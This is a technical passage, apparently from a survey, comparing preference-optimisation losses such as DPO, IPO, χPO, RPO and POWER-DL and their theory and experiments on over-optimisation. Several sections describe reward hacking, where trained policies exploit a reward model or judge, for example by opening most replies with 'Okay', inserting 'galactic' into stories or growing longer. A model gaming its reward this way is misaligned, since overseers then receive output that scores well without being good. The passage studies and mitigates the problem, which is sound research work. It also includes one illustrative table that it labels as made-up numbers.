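Human ratings can be used to check the judge, but they are expensive and depend on who the raters are. A small sample of ratings is most useful if it covers answers from both early and late checkpoints, since the judge may become less accurate as the policy changes. Human labels can also help correct the judge. When Li and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human choices, its tendency to wrongly favour related models was 17.8 points greater than its tendency to wrongly reject them. Adjusting its scores with a held-out set cut this gap to 7.3 points, but trying to correct the bias through the prompt did not help.

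Tasks with known answers, such as arithmetic, avoid most of these problems. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on such questions. If training never targeted arithmetic and the score still drops, the policy has probably lost a general ability. A steady score doesn't rule out over-optimisation, because a policy can become long-winded or flattering and still add correctly.

The Command R researchers tested factual recall on two sets of questions, with 3,610 and 7,993 items. Policies that gave preferred answers a higher likelihood generally recalled more facts, even though the best win rates came at a middling likelihood. Choosing a policy by win rate alone could therefore sacrifice some factual accuracy. The main score measured word overlap with the reference answer, which penalises correct answers that are worded differently. A GPT-4o judge gave higher scores but showed the same trend.

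### Finding out what the policy exploits

None of these measures shows which behaviour training has encouraged. To find out, someone has to read answers from early and late checkpoints and count the behaviours that have become more common. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated this for reinforcement learning with a reward model. Every five steps, a language model read 32 sampled answers with their reward scores and looked for undesirable patterns that the reward seemed to encourage. A second model then checked every answer for those patterns.

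In a counselling task with no penalty for repetitive patterns, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a story-writing task, nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic". Meanwhile, the reward score rose and scores on outside benchmarks fell. A single reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, so someone reading answers one at a time could easily miss the problem. Comparing answers to the same prompts from different checkpoints would also work for detecting it under DPO and IPO.

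### A protocol for comparing DPO and IPO

A fair comparison trains DPO and IPO from the same reference model, on the same pairs in the same order, and sums log-probabilities over tokens in both. Since the best coefficients reported for IPO are often lower, a reasonable first sweep is seven values of β from 0.01 to 10 for DPO and seven values of τ from 0.003 to 3 for IPO. If the best result is at the end of a range, it needs extending.

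Some runs peak very early, so checkpoints at 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the first epoch are more useful than evenly spaced ones. Judging 256 answers from each of the 84 checkpoints across all runs takes about 21,500 verdicts, enough to draw a rough curve of win rate against KL divergence for each loss. The KL estimate, win rate and average length can all come from the same answers, sampled at a temperature of 1. The judge should come from a different model family than the models that wrote or labelled the training pairs.

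The next step is to find DPO and IPO checkpoints with nearly equal KL divergence, at several points along the curves, and judge them on about 2,000 new prompts. At that size, a difference of more than about 3 points is unlikely to be sampling noise. Repeating the selected runs with three seeds shows whether the difference is larger than the variation between runs. The results might look like this, with made-up numbers:

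| Checkpoint | KL divergence | Win rate | Average tokens | Arithmetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1, end of epoch | 40 | 50% | 62 | 66% |
| IPO, τ = 0.1, end of epoch | 12 | 59% | 41 | 71% |
| DPO, β = 0.1, 10% of epoch | 12 | 58% | 42 | 71% |
| IPO, τ = 0.01, end of epoch | 40 | 51% | 60 | 66% |

At equal coefficients, IPO finishes 9 points ahead of DPO. But at KL divergences of 12 and 40, the two methods are only a point apart. Length and arithmetic performance also match at equal KL. In this case, IPO's lead comes only from moving the policy less.

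If the win rate in the last row were 57% instead, IPO would have a real advantage at high KL, and answer length might help explain it. If IPO's answers averaged 90 tokens, the judge might be favouring longer answers, which a length-corrected win rate or a sample of human judgements could test. If they averaged 40 tokens, IPO might have avoided the lengthening that hurt DPO, and a DPO run with a length penalty would show whether length accounted for the whole difference.

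## Other regularised objectives and their results

Few of the alternatives to IPO have been compared with DPO at equal KL divergence. Most of the evidence for them is benchmark scores or win rates at a shared β. IPO changes only the target for the margin, while several of these methods add information that the margin leaves out, such as the probability of the preferred answer or the amount of data behind it.

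### Making large increases expensive

Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), which Huang and colleagues introduced, targets answers that the data rarely cover. It keeps DPO's logistic loss but scores answers differently. Let z be the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). DPO gives an answer the score β log z, and χPO gives it β φ(z):

φ(z) = z + log z

L_χPO = −average of log σ(clip[β φ(z_w) − β φ(z_l)])

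The clip limits the difference within a pair to ±2R, where R is the largest possible true reward. The loss is flat beyond that limit, so training stops widening the difference, much as it does with SLiC.

The table shows how far an answer's probability has to move to reach a given score, in units of β.

| Score | z under DPO | z under χPO |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
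| 5 | 148 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 485 million | 17.2 |

Lowering an answer's probability works almost exactly as in DPO. But when the probability is raised above the reference, each extra point of score adds an amount roughly equal to the reference probability, instead of multiplying the answer's probability by 2.7 as in DPO.

The z term comes from the chi-squared divergence, which penalises the squared distance of z from 1, and the log z term comes from a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues keep the KL penalty because, with a chi-squared penalty alone, the optimal policy can give some answers zero probability, and DPO's method of recovering the reward from the policy then fails. Their proof holds for any positive weight on the KL penalty.

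### Why a KL penalty gives no such guarantee

Suppose a reward learned from the reference policy's answers has an average squared error of ε² on those answers. What matters is its error on the trained policy's answers, which is the average of z · |error| over the reference's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √C · ε, where

C = average of z over the trained policy's answers = 1 + 2 · (chi-squared divergence)

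C is the coverage coefficient. A chi-squared penalty therefore grows with the amount by which the learned reward could be wrong, and a KL penalty does not. In the earlier example, where an answer's probability rises from one in a million to 0.5, the KL divergence is only 6.2, but C is about 250,000, so the error could be 500 times as large as it is on the reference model's answers.

χPO's guarantee bounds how far the trained policy's average true reward can fall below that of any chosen comparison policy. With n preference pairs, the bound shrinks like √(C\*/n), where C\* is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient. The data only have to cover the policy one hopes to match, which is what partial coverage means here. Comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent.

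The theorem's conditions are demanding. People's preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model, both answers in every pair must come from the reference policy, the model must be able to represent the best policy, and the implicit rewards must be bounded. Reaching the √(C\*/n) rate also requires tuning β to C\*, which nobody knows in advance, although a default β gives the slightly worse rate of C\*/√n. The bound also includes a factor of e^(2R), which is 7.4 when R is 1 but about 22,000 when R is 5. The theorem therefore describes how the error scales but is of little use for predicting its size.

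### Two rare answers that the data cannot tell apart

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prompt that has four answers. The reference policy gives a₀ a probability of one half, a₁ and a₂ 1/(2n) each, and a₃ the rest. The true rewards are 0.5 for a₀, 1 for a₁ and 0 for the others. The learner considers only two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of a₁ and a₂.

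In about one in seven datasets, neither rare answer appears in any comparison. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. The table shows the consequences for n = 1,000. A policy that always gives a₀ would earn 0.5.

| β | Probability of a₂, DPO | True reward, DPO | Probability of a₂, χPO | True reward, χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.024 | 0.49 |
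| 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.003 | 0.48 |
| 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.002 | 0.43 |

Even at its best β, near 0.15, DPO loses more reward than χPO does at β = 0.05. χPO also works over a much wider range of β. At β = 0.15, χPO does worse than DPO because the same coefficient keeps it closer to the reference policy. The example also reproduces likelihood displacement: at β = 0.05, DPO cuts the probability of a₀ from 0.5 to 0.04, although a₀ is the best answer in the data.

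Rashidinejad and Tian object that this failure requires training to change the model's scores for answers absent from the data, which gradient descent would not do if every answer had its own parameter. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it is weaker for language models, where answers share parameters and training does move probability to answers nobody compared.

### χPO on summaries

The experiments with χPO are small. Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts, using three random seeds per setting, and measured win rates against a baseline with GPT-4o as the judge.

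| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At each method's best setting, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the standard error of 1 to 2 points. The large gaps all come from long runs or a very small β, where a DPO user would have stopped sooner or raised β. χPO also over-optimises, losing 8 points between two and four passes at β = 0.05. At equal β, its KL divergence was much lower than DPO's, so it is still unclear whether χPO does better at the same KL divergence.

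The results do support the claim that χPO tolerates a badly chosen regularisation coefficient, β. Tang and colleagues found that at small β none of their losses, including IPO, was much better than the others at keeping the policy close to the reference policy. χPO's win rate stayed above 50% at β = 0.005, in a different set-up but on the same kind of task.

### Adding back the preferred answer's likelihood

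χPO still scores only the two answers in each pair. A simpler remedy for probability that drifts to unseen answers is to reward the policy directly for giving the preferred one. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, call this regularised preference optimisation (RPO):

L_RPO = L_DPO − ηβ · average of log π(y_w | x)

The added term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, so other papers call the method DPO+SFT. β only scales each pair's gradient, whereas η changes its direction, which adjusting the margin's target cannot do.

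Liu and colleagues derive the term from a contest between a policy and an adversary. For any policy, the adversary chooses the reward function that makes the policy's answers look worst compared with some baseline answers, but is penalised for contradicting the labels. The learner then chooses the policy whose worst case is best. If no data cover an answer, the adversary can give it a low reward without penalty, so the policy gains nothing by moving probability there. Under a condition discussed below, the order of the two choices can be swapped. The best policy for a fixed reward then has the same exponential form as in DPO's derivation, and substituting it leaves the DPO loss plus the likelihood of the baseline answers.

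The choice of baseline matters more than one might expect from the formula. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, in which a beat b once and nobody compared c with either. The last row of the table uses the same loss but takes the reference policy's own answers as the baseline, with β and the weight on the added term both set to 1.

| Policy | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
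| DPO, one of many minima | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| DPO plus likelihood of the preferred answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO plus likelihood of the reference's answers | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Adding the preferred answer's likelihood stops the policy from raising c's probability, but it makes the policy certain of a from a single label. With the reference's answers as the baseline, c's probability is unchanged and the margin between a and b is finite. Liu and colleagues allow either baseline and use the preferred answers in their experiments. The preferred answer's likelihood could also be added to IPO, whose finite target would keep b's probability above zero, though c's would still fall to zero.

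### The convexity condition

Like χPO's guarantee, RPO's requires the data to cover only the policy one hopes to match. Its error bound has an extra term that grows with that policy's KL divergence from the reference. The guarantee also requires that swapping the order in which the learner and the adversary choose doesn't change the result. This holds when the set of candidate reward functions is convex (any weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate) or has a similar property.

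Huang and colleagues extend the four-answer example to prove that the method can fail without this property. The two candidate reward functions lead to policies that give the reference's answers the same likelihood, so the added term cannot favour either one. The term would have favoured the average of the two if it had been available, because the average gives a₁ and a₂ the same middling reward as a₀, so neither rare answer becomes more likely relative to a₀.

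They conclude that DPO+SFT isn't enough to mitigate over-optimisation. The proof shows only that the guarantee doesn't extend to every set of reward functions. A set with two members is an extreme case. A language model with billions of parameters can probably represent something close to the average of two reward functions, even though its set of possible rewards isn't convex.

### Small gains over DPO

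Liu and colleagues tested RPO by repeating the training of two public chat models, Zephyr-beta and Zephyr-gemma, which each have about seven billion parameters. They set η to 0.005 and kept all other settings the same as for DPO.

| Measure | Beta, DPO | Beta, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 17.3% | 21.0% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
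| The same, corrected for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, RPO beat DPO 56% of the time with one model and 54% with the other. Each figure comes from 150 examples and has a standard error of about 4 points, so neither differs clearly from 50%.

Preferred answers stayed more likely under RPO than under DPO, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that RPO reduces over-optimisation. But RPO includes a term that rewards the likelihood of preferred answers, which nearly guarantees this result, and a falling likelihood is a poor guide to quality. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment is better evidence for adding a likelihood term, because the answers that gained probability there were harmful and the extra term prevented the loss of refusals.

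### DPO-Positive

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug*, applies its correction only when the preferred answer has become less likely than it was under the reference:

−log σ(β(h − λ · max(0, log[π_ref(y_w | x) / π(y_w | x)])))

Suppose training has lowered the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 7. The margin h is then 5, so the DPO loss has fallen. With λ = 5, DPO-Positive subtracts 10 from the margin, leaving −5, and the loss on this pair stays high until the log-probability of the preferred answer recovers.

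Once the preferred answer's probability has recovered, the loss is the same as DPO's and still pushes the margin towards infinity. On a single unanimous pair, the preferred answer can have a low probability even at the exact minimum, because the penalty is finite and the margin can outgrow it as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. DPO-Positive therefore changes how training proceeds more than where it would end. Pal and colleagues reported better results than DPO on a range of datasets, including some whose paired answers differ a lot.

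### Taking the target from a reward model

None of these additions changes the fact that the loss takes one label as certain. Fisch and colleagues' remedy is to train a reward model r̂ first and fit the policy's implicit reward to its scores:

average of [r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) − βh]²

If r̂ rated every preferred answer ½ above the rejected one, the distillation loss would be the IPO loss with τ = β, multiplied by a constant. Distillation keeps IPO's finite target but lets it vary between pairs, so a clear preference can get a wider gap than a doubtful one if the reward model can distinguish them.

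The loss can also use pairs that nobody labelled, because a reward model can score any two answers. Adding these pairs shrinks the set of policies that minimise the loss equally well. If developers use only the original pairs, the loss still depends only on the margin between the two answers in each pair, so training can still raise the probability of unseen answers.

A policy distilled from a reward model inherits that model's mistakes. To address this, Fisch and colleagues distil from a family of reward models, hoping that at least one represents people's preferences reasonably well. They report that this makes the policy more robust when the annotations are skewed. But if every model in the family learned from labels that favour length, they may all share that bias. The method also loses the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

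### POWER-DL

Rashidinejad and Tian's method addresses poor answers that won a rare comparison by luck as well as good ones that lost by luck. For the lucky winners they use an adversary like Liu and colleagues', but replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus that gives less weight to longer answers. Let ℓ be an answer's log-probability divided by its length in tokens. The loss is

−average of log σ(β[ℓ_w − ℓ_l + 1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|]) − ηβ · average of ℓ_w

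The reference policy no longer appears. In the guarantee, RPO's penalty for moving far from the reference is replaced by the logarithm of the product of vocabulary size and maximum answer length, which is about 18 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of up to 1,000 tokens. The data may come from any model. The derivation again swaps the order of two choices, so it needs a regularity condition on the reward functions, as RPO's does.

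The second component, dynamic labels, deals with unlucky losers. Every label l starts at 1. At each step it moves a fraction γ of the way towards the value that would make the pair's gradient zero. When all the labels for a pair agree, that value is σ(d), the policy's current preference, where d is the difference between the two answers' parameters. In continuous time the two quantities change together:

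rate of change of d = a · (l − σ(d))

rate of change of l = −γ · (l − σ(d))

Here a is the learning rate times the pair's share of the dataset. The sum γd + al stays constant, so the end point is easy to find. If d starts at zero and γ = 0.01, a pair with a = 0.5 ends with a 94% preference for the winning answer. A pair with a = 0.001 ends at 51%, because its label fades before the policy has moved much.

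This method addresses thin data by moving the policy less on pairs with less evidence, which neither DPO nor IPO does. How well it carries over to language models is less certain, because almost every pair in their preference data appears exactly once, so counts can't separate the well-supported pairs from the rest. The labels that last are presumably those the model learns quickly, either because similar pairs support them or because they follow an easy pattern, such as length.

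### Six losses on one benchmark

Of the experiments covered here, only Rashidinejad and Tian's compare most of these methods with IPO. The table adds the other methods to the earlier comparison of DPO and IPO. It shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with either existing or sampled answers in the preference pairs.

| Method | HelpSteer2, existing | HelpSteer2, sampled | UltraFeedback, existing | UltraFeedback, sampled |
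|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.0% | 33.4% | 4.8% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| IPO | 20.1% | 43.0% | 10.6% | 36.6% |
| DPO+SFT | 18.3% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 46.0% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.3% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 43.2% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

With 805 prompts, differences under about 4 points may be noise. χPO was 7 to 9 points behind DPO on existing answers and equal or slightly ahead on sampled ones. This fits the theory, which assumes that the pairs come from the reference policy. χPO and DPO+SFT both did worse than IPO on HelpSteer2 and better on UltraFeedback. DPO shows the same pattern, so IPO's performance on UltraFeedback probably explains this more than anything specific to χPO or DPO+SFT.

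POWER-DL had the highest score in every column. Its largest gains over DPO, 13.0 points on AlpacaEval and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, were in the first setting, which had only about 7,000 pairs. In the other three settings it gained 4 to 6 points on AlpacaEval and 3 to 5 on Arena-Hard. Its lead on UltraFeedback with sampled answers depends on the length correction. The raw win rates were 43.8% for POWER-DL and 43.6% for DPO.

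Some of POWER-DL's gain may have little to do with rare answers. Like POWER-DL, SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens and drops the reference policy. It has no protection against sparse data, but it achieved about half of POWER-DL's improvement in the first setting. Removing the dynamic labels lowered POWER-DL's scores by 2 to 4 points. On school arithmetic, POWER-DL kept or improved the starting model's performance, while SimPO sometimes lowered it sharply.

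### When the reference holds the policy back

Most of these methods assume that the starting model is worth staying close to. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, question this and update the reference model during training. They either blend a little of the trained policy into it at each step or periodically replace it with a copy of the policy. They applied this to DPO, IPO and KTO (which uses single answers marked good or bad).

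Each time the policy is copied into the reference model, the margins reset to zero. Under IPO with τ = 0.1, a pair that has reached its target of 5 can then gain another 5, so three copies could take the total margin to 20. The target limits how far the policy moves between copies, but not how far it moves in total. Gorbatovski and colleagues report less over-optimisation with this method, although the extra movement would suggest more. Their policies kept performing well far from the original model and beat the versions with a fixed reference on dialogue and summarisation. If this result holds, distance from the original model is a weaker proxy for damage than is assumed in the case for IPO, and the speed of movement may matter as well.

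*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that training can stop too early on pairs that the reference ranks wrongly, because the loss measures improvement over the reference and not whether the policy now prefers the right answer. As shown earlier, IPO can reach its target while the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. DPO keeps favouring the chosen answer, but its updates weaken as the policy improves on the reference. If the reference favours the rejected answer by 10 in log-probability, the pair has only about half its initial weight by the time DPO at β = 0.1 has made the two answers equally likely.

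If the objective treated the reference model as neutral on pairs where it disagrees with the label, training would keep pushing the policy until it ranked the preferred response higher. But sometimes the reference is right and the label is wrong, and we can't identify those cases from the pair alone.

### What open models use

Developers of open models have mostly used DPO with small changes. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues (2024) added a term to the loss for the preferred answer's likelihood, with a weight of 0.2, to stabilise training and stop that likelihood from falling. They also left formatting tokens out of the loss, because tokens that appear in both answers receive conflicting signals. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) compared several algorithms for *Tülu 3* and chose DPO with log-probabilities averaged over tokens.

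Two later releases, both from 2025, also use DPO or a variant of it. OLMo 3 was trained with DPO, partly on the pairs of strong and weak models' answers described earlier, on the view that a model can still learn from the contrast when imitating the strong answer no longer helps. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 uses anchored preference optimisation, a variant of DPO that controls more directly whether the preferred answer's probability rises. Hugging Face said it chose this objective because it is more stable.

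None of these four models uses IPO, χPO or POWER-DL. Their developers considered cost, familiarity and benchmark scores as well as resistance to reward hacking, so the absence of these three methods is weak evidence against them. The developers' changes address the likelihood of the preferred answer and the effect of length, which setting a target for the margin does not control.

| Method | Cause it addresses | Main evidence | Gap |
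|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | Large increases for rarely covered answers | Win rate stayed above 50% at a β where DPO collapsed | No test at equal KL; weak on other models' answers |
| Added likelihood (RPO, DPO+SFT) | Probability moving to unseen answers | Prevented the loss of refusals; small gains over DPO elsewhere | Can become certain after one label; guarantee needs a convexity-type condition |
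| DPO-Positive | Preferred answers losing probability | Better benchmark results than DPO | Margin still has no finite target |
| Reward-model distillation | Single labels treated as certain | More robust to skewed annotations | Inherits the reward models' shared biases |
| POWER-DL | Chance labels on rare answers | Highest length-corrected score in four settings | Unclear which component helps; no test at equal KL |
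| Updated reference | A starting model that holds the policy back | Better than a fixed reference with DPO, IPO and KTO | No limit on total movement |

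## Training further on the model's own answers

The methods in the previous section all learn from a fixed set of preference pairs. In online training, the policy generates two new answers to a prompt, a labeller picks the better one, and the policy trains on that pair before generating more.

Training further on the model's own answers can correct drift that fixed pairs cannot. In the earlier example with answers a, b and c, nobody had compared c with another answer, and its probability could grow to 0.90 without changing the loss. If we sample both answers in each new pair from that policy, 18% of the pairs will compare c with a or b. A bad c will lose most of these comparisons, and training will make it less likely. Starting late slows the correction, because once c's probability is 0.99, only 2% of pairs will compare it with a or b.

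The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online comparisons can expose ranking failures that fixed pairs hide, but that they cover only answers the policy produces.

IPO also keeps the policy closer to the reference model when answers are sampled online, because the squared term in its loss then works like the KL penalty.

Sampling online has some theoretical support. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) studies a version of DPO that draws each new batch from the current policy. It proves a lower bound for any method that samples only from the starting policy, and reports an exponential difference in overhead between the two approaches.

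### The same loss with different answers

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training using the IPO loss for both, so only the source of the answers differed. They used an 11-billion-parameter gold model to relabel four public datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Offline runs trained the policy directly on these labels. Online runs used the same labels to train a proxy preference model, which then judged the policy's new answers. The policy and the proxy each had 770 million parameters.

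Online IPO also over-optimised, with win rates that rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. But at a given KL divergence, the online policies generally had higher win rates than the offline ones. Their peak win rates were also higher on all four datasets, especially for summaries and helpfulness. This was despite the offline runs having the advantage of more tuning, since the researchers swept the learning rate, coefficient and training length offline but used a single setting online.

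Training on the model's own answers gave higher quality at a given KL, whereas switching the loss from DPO to IPO had only moved policies along roughly the same curve of quality against KL. This is surprising because the proxy was trained on the same labels as the offline policy, so the online runs had no extra information about the gold model's preferences.

Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations:

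| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more answers | Train offline on the online run's pairs, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| Offline data contain weak answers | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline policies are worse at ranking pairs | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Little correlation |
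| The loss contrasts two answers | Train only on the winner of each pair | Gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Train policies of up to 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly |

The first test is the most informative because the shuffled pairs had the same answers and proxy labels as the online run, so neither coverage nor better labels can fully explain the gap. Training on those pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, and a little shuffling did no harm. The timing of the comparisons therefore matters, probably because shuffled pairs often compare answers that the policy is currently unlikely to write, which leaves its present mistakes uncorrected.

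Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each new pair came from the starting model. Developers who can't train online can therefore still benefit from sampling answers from the model they are about to train.

In the third test, ranking accuracy was again a poor guide to answer quality. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly, while online policies ranked only about half correctly but wrote better answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) also cautions, on theoretical grounds, that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward.

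### When the labeller is wrong

Asking people to judge every new answer is slow and expensive, so online training usually relies on a preference model. This gives the policy a separate model to exploit, as in the older RLHF pipeline. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the answers the preference model was trained on. They think this partly explains the fall in online win rates.

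A small example shows how a labeller's error becomes a policy's habit. Suppose the reference gives a bad answer 1% of the time and a good one 99% of the time. People would choose the bad answer in 10% of comparisons, but the labeller chooses it in 90%. Online IPO's best margin is then 0.4/τ in favour of the bad answer:

| τ | Probability of the bad answer after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 36% |
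| 0.05 | 97% |

Correct labels at τ = 0.1 would have lowered this probability to about 0.02%. More sampling doesn't help, because the labeller makes the same mistake each time. New human labels on the policy's latest answers would help if developers used them to retrain the labeller. IPO's bounded reward limits the damage at a large τ. DPO at β = 0.1 would raise the bad answer's probability to nearly 100%, although again, setting β equal to τ doesn't make the two methods regularise equally.

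### Online IPO as a game

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* shows what online IPO converges to if training succeeds. For each prompt, the current policy generates both answers, and a preference model estimates the probability that the first is better. The loss includes the pair in both orders, weighting one by that probability and the other by one minus it. Each update treats the sampled answers as fixed data, so no gradient passes through the sampling.

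At the optimum, the policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ π) / τ)

where p(y ≻ π) is the chance that y beats an answer drawn from the policy itself. Offline IPO has the same formula with a fixed distribution, μ, in place of π.

This condition describes a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Here, two players each choose a policy, and a player's payoff is

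chance of writing the preferred answer − τ · KL(own policy ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(other policy ‖ π_ref)

The average online IPO update provably points in the same direction as the update from self-play, in which a policy trains against a copy of itself. The resulting policy no longer depends on which answers were in an old dataset, but it still depends on the preference model. It is an equilibrium of that model's preferences, including the mistaken ones.

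Online DPO generally has a different optimum. With two possible answers, the two methods have the same optimum only if people are evenly split between the answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the policy that solves the original RLHF objective is a stationary point of both online and offline DPO.

A variant called IPO-MD samples both answers from a mixture of the policy and the reference, proportional to π^(1−m) · π_ref^m, where m is the mixing weight. Setting m = 0 gives online IPO, and m = 1 always samples from the reference. At IPO-MD's optimum, the mixture is the Nash equilibrium of the same game with τ replaced by τ/(1 − m). Sampling whole answers from this mixture is impractical, so the software approximates it by mixing the two models' log-probabilities one token at a time.

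The experiments trained policies with 770 million parameters to summarise news articles. The preference model had three billion parameters and had learned from about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. PaLM 2 compared the summaries. The table shows how often each method's summary beat one from another online method, averaged over pairs of runs with three random seeds per method.

| Method | Against online DPO | Against online SLiC | Against RLHF |
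|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 60.8% | 60.8% | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD | 60.0% | 59.4% | 77.8% |
| Online DPO | – | 49.3% | 72.7% |

Online IPO beat IPO-MD 51.5% of the time, which is within the variation between seeds. Its lead over DPO is larger than that variation and is the best result for IPO in any experiment covered here. The researchers swept τ separately for each method, so unequal coefficients don't explain the lead. However, they chose the best checkpoint of each method and didn't report KL divergence, so IPO may have reached a better peak without being any harder to over-optimise. At small values of τ, where over-optimisation is most likely, IPO and DPO behaved very similarly.

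The online versions of both methods also clearly beat the offline versions. The researchers caution that their set-up strongly favours online training, because the starting model already writes good summaries.

### How sampling changes IPO's optimum

IPO's best policy depends on which answers people compare, even in offline training. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out the consequences for one prompt with a finite list of answers. They assume the preference probabilities are known, both answers in a pair are drawn independently from μ, and μ gives every answer a positive probability. Their first results also assume a uniform reference policy.

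Suppose people prefer a to b 58% of the time, a to c 60% of the time, and b to c 92% of the time. If μ is uniform, b's average win rate is 0.61 and a's is 0.56, so IPO makes b the most likely answer even though most people prefer a to b. Chen and colleagues prove that every fixed μ fails in this way for some set of preferences.

Choosing μ to suit the preferences can fix this. In the example, IPO ranks a first when c makes up less than a fifth of the comparison answers. More generally, if one answer beats each of the others by a majority, some μ makes it IPO's most likely answer. If there is no such answer, some μ makes IPO rank every member of the Smith set above every other answer. The Smith set is the smallest group whose members all beat every outsider by a majority. The proofs place most of μ on the winning answers, so choosing μ this way requires knowing the preferences in advance.

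Ranking all the answers correctly is harder. Even when majority preferences form a consistent order, in some cases the choice of μ can put the best answer in any position except last. In others, no μ reproduces the whole order.

These problems disappear if preferences are strongly transitive. This means that whenever i ranks above j and j above k, people prefer i to k at least as strongly as they prefer i to j or j to k. The Bradley–Terry model has this property. IPO then never reverses the order, whatever the μ, but μ still affects the margins:

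τ · (margin between i and j) = average over k from μ of [p\*(i ≻ k) − p\*(j ≻ k)]

The bracket is i's advantage over j against opponent k. Shifting μ towards higher-ranked answers widens the margin if this advantage is concentrated on strong opponents. More exactly, for every m, the average advantage against the m best answers must be at least the average against all answers. The shift must also never increase from the best answer down the ranking.

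The earlier example, in which a always beats b and both always beat c, shows why the condition matters. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, IPO's best policies are:

| Source of comparison answers | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.964 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| The policy itself (online IPO) | 0.987 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

Sampling from the policy widens the margin between a and b from 3.3 to 5.0 but shrinks the margin between b and c, where the condition fails, from 3.3 to 0.07. Almost every comparison now includes a, which beats both b and c, so the training data contain little information about which of those two is worse. Online sampling therefore makes the policy favour its most likely answer more strongly and rank the answers it rarely writes less reliably.

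### What repeated rounds can do

Many developers train in rounds, where the latest policy generates the next set of answers and sometimes becomes the new reference. Chen and colleagues model this with two parameters, λ and α. A share λ of the comparison answers comes from the latest policy, and the rest come from a fixed source. The new reference is proportional to π^α · π_ref^(1−α), so α = 0 keeps the original reference and α = 1 replaces it with the latest policy. In the model, each round ends at IPO's exact optimum.

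If the rounds converge, the final policy has the same form as IPO's optimal policy, but with τ(1 − α) in place of τ. At α = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, it is as weakly regularised as a policy with τ = 0.01 and a fixed reference. Updating the reference can therefore remove most of the regularisation that τ appears to provide.

The rounds may also never settle. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability ½ + g, and the original reference and the fixed source are both uniform. A policy that gives all three answers exactly equal probability stays there. But Chen and colleagues prove that a policy that starts close to that point oscillates around it instead of converging when

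α² + g²λ² / (3τ²) > 1

With g = 0.25, τ = 0.1 and a fixed reference, this happens when more than about 69% of the answers come from the latest policy. At α = 1, any share above zero is enough. The result doesn't directly apply to online IPO, because online IPO refreshes its answers after each small update rather than after reaching an optimum.

They also give a condition that guarantees convergence from any starting policy that gives every answer a positive probability:

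α + (λ / 2τ) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1

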